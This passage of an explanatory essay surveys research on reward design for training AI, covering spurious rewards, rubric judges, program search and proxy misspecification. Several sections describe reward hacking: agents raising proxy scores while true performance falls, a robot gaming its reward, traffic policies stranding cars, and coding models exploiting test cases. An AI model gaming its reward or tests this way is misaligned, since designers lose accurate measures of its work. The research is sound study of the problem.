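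Recording which questions had reversed rewards takes about 0.97 bits per question, or 9,700 bits for 10,000 questions. So the errors made the reward much less compressible but lowered the model's score by less than four points. Tolerance for errors varies between models, though, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are also far more damaging than random ones.

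### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about which answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Accuracy also rose by 16.4 points when they rewarded only the format of the answer, and by 24.6 points when they rewarded wrong answers.

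Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the Qwen gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

Random rewards cannot teach the model which answers are right, so they must work by making it use an ability it already has. One such ability is solving mathematics problems by writing code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of responses with reasoning in code rose from about 65 per cent to over 90 per cent under spurious rewards, and accuracy rose with it. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt.

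*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With a typical limit of 20 per cent, training stops raising a probability at 1.2 times its old value and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit of 0.72 but not the upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones. Likely tokens therefore become likelier, and so do habits such as reasoning in code.

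Other researchers doubt that clipping explains the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's responses are. Gupta and Joshi also describe an argument that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that gains depend on how strong the model already is.

A third explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. On a benchmark the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

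Memorised answers would explain why the gains shrink on newer problems, but there may be other causes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random rewards to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. Early versions hardly improved with either random or correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy when they started from versions saved midway through training.

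A starting score that is too low can also exaggerate these gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that, to support a claim of improved reasoning, the trained model should at least outscore the untrained model given a standard prompt with a few worked examples. A higher test score after training is therefore weak evidence that a particular reward works, unless the experimenters also trained the model with random rewards and tested several families of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

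### Scoring the steps or using a rubric

A final-answer check gives full credit to a lucky guess and no credit to a nearly correct solution. Scoring each step could fix both problems. Labels for intermediate steps made long parities learnable, but those labels were exact. The scores for a language model's reasoning usually come from a process reward model, which is a network trained to judge individual steps, and these networks make mistakes.

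In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43 per cent of the reward gained in training with a process reward model disappeared when the experimenters rephrased the responses, so much of the apparent progress was in wording. In another, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71 to 31 per cent when step scores were the only reward. The second study avoided this drop by using step scores only when every attempt at a problem had failed and the final-answer check therefore provided no signal.

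Tasks such as giving medical advice have no single correct answer. Developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet, and have another language model judge whether the response meets each one. The content of a rubric matters more than its length:

- Models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while those trained with rubrics written without such answers scored 32.0.
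- Leaving criteria out reduced performance gradually, but reversing their meaning cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

A single word can reverse a criterion, so a rubric nearly the same length as the original can be far worse than a much shorter one.

The judge's errors also matter. When a weak judge scored medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. A judge's accuracy on a benchmark is an imperfect guide to how well it will train a model, since a judge that used checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better language models.

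These studies used different models and tasks, so they do not support an overall ranking of the three kinds of reward. For problems with a known answer, checking the final answer is a sensible default because it takes little compute and is mostly reliable. Step scores are most useful when no attempt succeeds, and rubrics are most useful when there is no answer to check.

### Searching for programs with a language model

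A language model can also replace random mutation in an evolutionary search, as in AlphaEvolve, which Google introduced in 2025. The user supplies a program, part of which the system may edit, and an evaluator that runs the program and returns a score. According to *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a language model proposes edits, the evaluator scores the results, and the system stores the best programs as starting points for further edits.

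Google's uses of program search include data-centre scheduling, simpler chip circuits and faster matrix multiplication, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026). The goal is often a single object, such as a better circuit, so the result does not have to generalise to other problems.

The evaluator can be very simple. In an example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the program outputs the centres of some circles, and the evaluator rejects invalid output, calculates the radius and returns it as the score, so any increase in the radius raises the score. If the evaluator instead returned 1 for beating the best known radius and 0 otherwise, every program would score 0 until one broke the record.

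*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies AlphaEvolve to a wide range of mathematical problems and reports that continuous scores guided the search better than discrete ones in some cases. In one of these, a score based on distances made the search faster and more successful.

To see why distances help, suppose the task is to place 30 points so that no two are less than 1 apart. An all-or-nothing score gives 0 to an arrangement with one pair 0.99 apart, and also to one with all the points crowded together. A score that adds up how far each pair falls short of 1 gives the first arrangement a penalty of only 0.01 and the second a much larger one. The two scoring rules take about the same amount of code. The continuous score can still mislead, because moving one pair apart may push other points together. This may be one reason the mathematicians claim an advantage only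 in some cases.

Writing a scoring rule can take longer than running the search. The project on ranking functions looked for a quantity that decreases as a procedure in algebraic geometry simplifies a singular shape. Revising the scoring rule until it matched the mathematical goal took the most time. For example, the rule had to allow the quantity to stay constant for a limited number of steps before it fell. Some programs appeared perfect only because the tests were weak.

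A high score on a finite set of tests also doesn't prove that a program always works. The mathematicians found that programs generalised better when they gave the system a more restricted set of inputs.

### Whether easy checking means easy training

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a predictor other than description length in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" is that the more easily people can check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

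- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- One can check many solutions at once.
- The verdict closely matches the solution's quality.
- One can rank solutions by how good they are.

None of these properties requires a short description, and a short description does not guarantee any of them.

| Task | Description of success | Checking a solution | Finding a solution |
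|---|---|---|---|
| Find a diet that lengthens life | one line | takes years | unknown |
| Match an answer key for 10,000 problems | 10,000 answers | instant | depends on the model |
| Find the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number | one line and the number | instant | infeasible in practice |

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. But he points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. Nearly all popular benchmarks therefore share those properties, so they can't be used to test whether tasks without them are harder to train on. DeepSeek's experience is better evidence because it concerns a single model. The company could run thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but only hundreds on tasks without a reliable reward.

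Factoring large numbers is a counterexample to the law as Wei states it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that internet security depends on problems like this, whose solutions are quick to check but practically impossible to find. A 2,048-bit number has more than 10^305 possible prime factors half its length. Factoring has the first four of Wei's properties but lacks the fifth, because nobody knows a useful way to score how close a wrong guess is.

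Wei limits his prediction to tasks that are "possible to solve", which may exclude factoring. But then the prediction is useful only to someone who already knows which tasks are possible. His fifth property comes closest to what the experiments on rewards and program search support, because it requires a score that distinguishes between failed attempts.

He suggests that an all-or-nothing reward can meet this requirement when averaged over many examples. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. With 1,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and a success rate of one in a million per attempt, the average has a 98 per cent chance of being exactly zero.

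Even a task with all five properties may be out of reach for a particular model. Early versions of OLMo-2 barely improved when trained with correct rewards, while later versions did improve. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights, however good the evaluator is. They suggest classifying the problems it fails to solve as "AlphaEvolve-hard". This label would describe the problem and the system together, as a success rate does, and researchers could assign it only after trying the search.

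## When an easily optimised objective leaves out what was wanted

An agent can become very good at raising its score without getting any better at the task its designer intended. The robot that earned reward by holding a pair of scissors slightly open, for example, was optimising a proxy reward, which is the reward that training actually uses. The true reward is a score that would fully capture what the designer wants, and often nobody can measure it. Success at the intended task therefore needs to be measured separately from success at raising the proxy.

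Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, observe that designers settle for proxies because proxies are easier to measure or optimise than the true reward. For example, a video site that wants satisfied users may optimise watch time instead.

### Four goals that share a resource

Leaving a quantity out of a proxy does the most damage when that quantity competes with the rewarded ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content recommendation site whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four quantities. They compete for users' attention and screen space, so the sum of their squares can be at most 100.

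The designers reward only revenue and quality, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the two rewarded quantities start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The table shows what happens if the system raises the rewarded pair together by lowering the other pair together.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True utility |
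|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy works well at first because the site started with too little revenue and quality. After the third row, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good. Gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy reward uses up the last two points of diversity and well-being.

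Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted quantity is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded quantity, so the state would not be final. In the example, rewarding diversity as well would raise the final utility to 17.3, above its starting level, but well-being would still end at zero.

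In this example, the loss stops growing once the omitted quantities reach zero. If they can keep falling, the damage depends on how people value them. Suppose the sum of the four quantities is limited to 20, and utility is also their sum. Moving resources from one to another then leaves utility unchanged, so even a very incomplete proxy need not do harm. But if the benefit of each quantity levels off as it grows and drops without limit as it shrinks, gains in some cannot make up for losses in others. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any given level.

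Adding "diversity" and "well-being" to the formula would take only a few more words, but we may not know how to measure them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore favour updating the proxy regularly as the situation changes. A designer who looked at the site after the third row could stop there, or start rewarding whatever had become scarce.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify exactly. They calculate how much information about the designer's wishes a reward must contain for an extremely capable agent to maximise it safely.

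In their model, the true reward gives every possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent a message of k bits, which may be code, a set of human judgements or anything else, and the agent builds a proxy reward from it. The agent also learns how its environment works, then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they score only outcomes, whereas training a system to imitate people's actions scores the actions.

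They call performance catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a threshold V, set somewhere between two cases. In the first, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but mostly harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a randomly chosen reward and may rearrange the whole world into something nobody wants.

The main theorem states that, to reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

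(1/p) × D(V, v)

bits of information about the true reward, so the message must be at least that long. Here v is slightly above the average true reward from maximising a reward chosen in ignorance. The number p is the probability that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. D measures how far V is from v:

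D(V, v) = V log2(V/v) + (1 − V) log2((1 − V)/(1 − v))

If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

A simplified case explains the multiplication. Suppose all outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the environment allows only one group, which the designer cannot predict. The agent will choose the available outcome with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in every group. Picking out a safe outcome in one group takes about 10 bits, so doing this for all 1,000 groups takes about 10,000 bits.

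Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains the software of a power grid. An outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. This estimate is doubtful, because the formula depends on the bits needed to identify some safe outcome, not to write one out in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to identify one. Terabytes per outcome would be needed only if safe outcomes were almost inconceivably rare.

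The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about a nearly identical one. This makes the true reward a table with no pattern, like the function whose scores come from coin flips. The theorem is therefore not evidence that human preferences are complex, because it assumes they are. If the true reward could be described in a million bits and the designer knew that description, a million-bit message would be enough to convey it.

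A second version of the theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into categories and giving every outcome in a category the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits would remain enormous, but they treat the outcomes in a category as either all attainable or all unattainable. This is implausible for broad categories. "The grid keeps running with its safety limits intact" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could bring about at least one of them in most environments.

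Two further assumptions are that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent finds the exact maximum. If either is dropped, a short message could be enough. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of and revising the reward as it acts. They also prove that, under a mild condition, a proxy with any positive number of bits can be useful if the optimisation is weak enough. They weaken it by penalising the agent for moving far from a harmless starting policy. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early.

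### Errors in short and long specifications

A short reward specification cannot contain much information about the designer's wishes, but a longer one helps only if it adds correct information. The theorem therefore does not favour long specifications in general. Short specifications are also easier to inspect, because a reviewer can check each term and think through how an agent might increase its value. If each term has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a mistake, a reward with 12 terms has a 46 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake.

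Inspection works less well for finding omissions. In the content example, both rewarded quantities are worth having, so a reviewer who checks each term separately will find nothing wrong. The more likely cause of failure therefore shifts from missing terms to added ones as rewards get longer.

A term added to the reward can do great harm even if it is small and sensible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give some reward for a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose reaching the goal brings 100 points, and the agent must then wait about 50 steps before trying again. An agent that pursues the goal averages roughly 2 points per step. If the designer adds 5 points per step for being at a halfway point, the agent does better by staying there forever. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem.

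A learned reward is a very long specification, since it includes all the reward model's weights, and nobody can check it line by line. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the errors in such a model with the formula

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable a response really is, s is an irrelevant feature that the training data happened to favour, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.7. A response with q = 0.9 and s = 0 earns 0.63, while one with q = 0.5 and s = 1 earns 0.65. Optimisation chooses the worse response although the true quality has more than twice the weight of the irrelevant feature. The paper also constructs a case in which training on such a reward lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

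DeepSeek avoided learned rewards on reasoning tasks for a similar reason, but a rule-based reward is safer only if it covers nearly everything the designer cares about.

### Measuring the gap as optimisation increases

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin treatment and a video game. They trained policy networks of very different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. For five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of those it fell suddenly. The pattern varied with the kind of error in the proxy.

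| Error in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different quantities from the true reward | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 |

Nine hand-made cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that optimising the wrong quantities is more dangerous than giving the right ones the wrong weights. Wrong weights can still matter, as in the video game, where longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

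One traffic experiment replaced the objective "minimise the average commute" with "maximise the average speed", which is about as short to state. The policies controlled a few cars joining a motorway. Smaller networks let these cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept them waiting on the ramp, which raised the average speed because most cars were already on the motorway. The average commute became much longer because the waiting cars never reached their destinations.

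Whether a case counts as a failure can depend on whose wishes define the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the cost to a patient with little money. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin saves money only if preventing each visit takes fewer than about 4,200 units. A patient who cared only about health would prefer the larger network.

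A designer could miss these failures by checking only whether the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy, both early in training and when the proxy was at its highest. It was usually positive, even in some cases where the true reward fell. The correlation describes behaviour the policy already produces, but further optimisation searches for unusual behaviour that raises the proxy.

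Researchers call it overoptimisation when further gains on a learned proxy reward start to lower the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the experimenters used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model to label pairs of responses instead. They trained other reward models on those labels, then optimised language models against the learned rewards while recording the gold score.

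The later paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the resulting formula for the change in the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, with natural logarithms, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and returns to its starting value at about 55, while the learned reward can keep rising throughout.

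The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the original study found no equally clear law for the amount of training data. So making the description of the learned reward longer by adding weights is not the same as adding information about what people want.

The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the evidence supports the shape of the curve more than the exact equation. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of a response. A bias towards simple patterns helps networks generalise when the target is simple, but it can also lead a model trained on preferences for good answers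 to favour long ones.

These are controlled experiments with stand-ins for human judgement, but DeepSeek met the same problem when training a large model with preference-based rewards. For coding agents, Marklund and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a 2026 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini that measures how readily language models exploit test cases. In both settings, the score can rise without the work getting better.

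### Inferring the reward from behaviour

If people cannot write down what they want, a machine might work it out by watching them. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward that explains their behaviour, but many rewards will fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest one does not solve this problem.

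Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, each row of the table explains this equally well.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Likes tea more | Chooses what they like most |
| Likes coffee more | Chooses what they like least |
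| Likes nothing | Chooses tea regardless |
| Likes doing exactly what they do | Chooses what they like most |

More observations would not help, because the argument already assumes that the machine knows what the person would do in every situation. For any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy.

A preference for short descriptions does not remove the wrong explanations. A program for either of the last two rows needs only the person's policy and a few fixed instructions. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so the length of these explanations is within a constant of the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language. They are also useless to a machine meant to help the person, because every policy maximises a reward that is always zero, and a reward for doing what the person does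 leads only to imitation, mistakes included.

The second row is more dangerous. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the description, since it only replaces "most" with "least". A machine that adopted the reversed reward and pursued it competently would work against the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the shortest one. It has to describe human biases in detail, including how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for deciding.

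The arguments for this conjecture show that the correct explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. If human behaviour comes from desires and an imperfect way of pursuing them, the shortest program may contain both. The same reasoning would also count against physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists every event, yet physicists do well by preferring simple theories.

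The comparison with physics is limited, because rival physical theories usually predict different results in some experiment, while all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere. Even if the correct pair is the simplest, its reversal is at most a few bits longer, and a change of programming language could undo that difference. The claim that simplicity cannot reliably separate a reward from its opposite is therefore better supported than the conjecture about complexity.

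Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People constantly infer one another's preferences and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others want and how others reason. A machine could start from similar assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries two. One is that people are close to rational, so training starts with a planner that pursues rewards perfectly and then adjusts it to fit people's behaviour. The other is that the rewards are known for some tasks, so the machine can learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer rewards in others.

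Known biases can even make it easier to infer what a person values from their behaviour. In the small simulated environments of *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person always took a detour to the larger of two rewards, whether or not the nearer one was worth anything. A short-sighted person went to the nearer one whenever it had some value, so their choice revealed more about both rewards. But an observer who mistook the short-sighted person for a rational one would conclude that they valued the nearer reward more.
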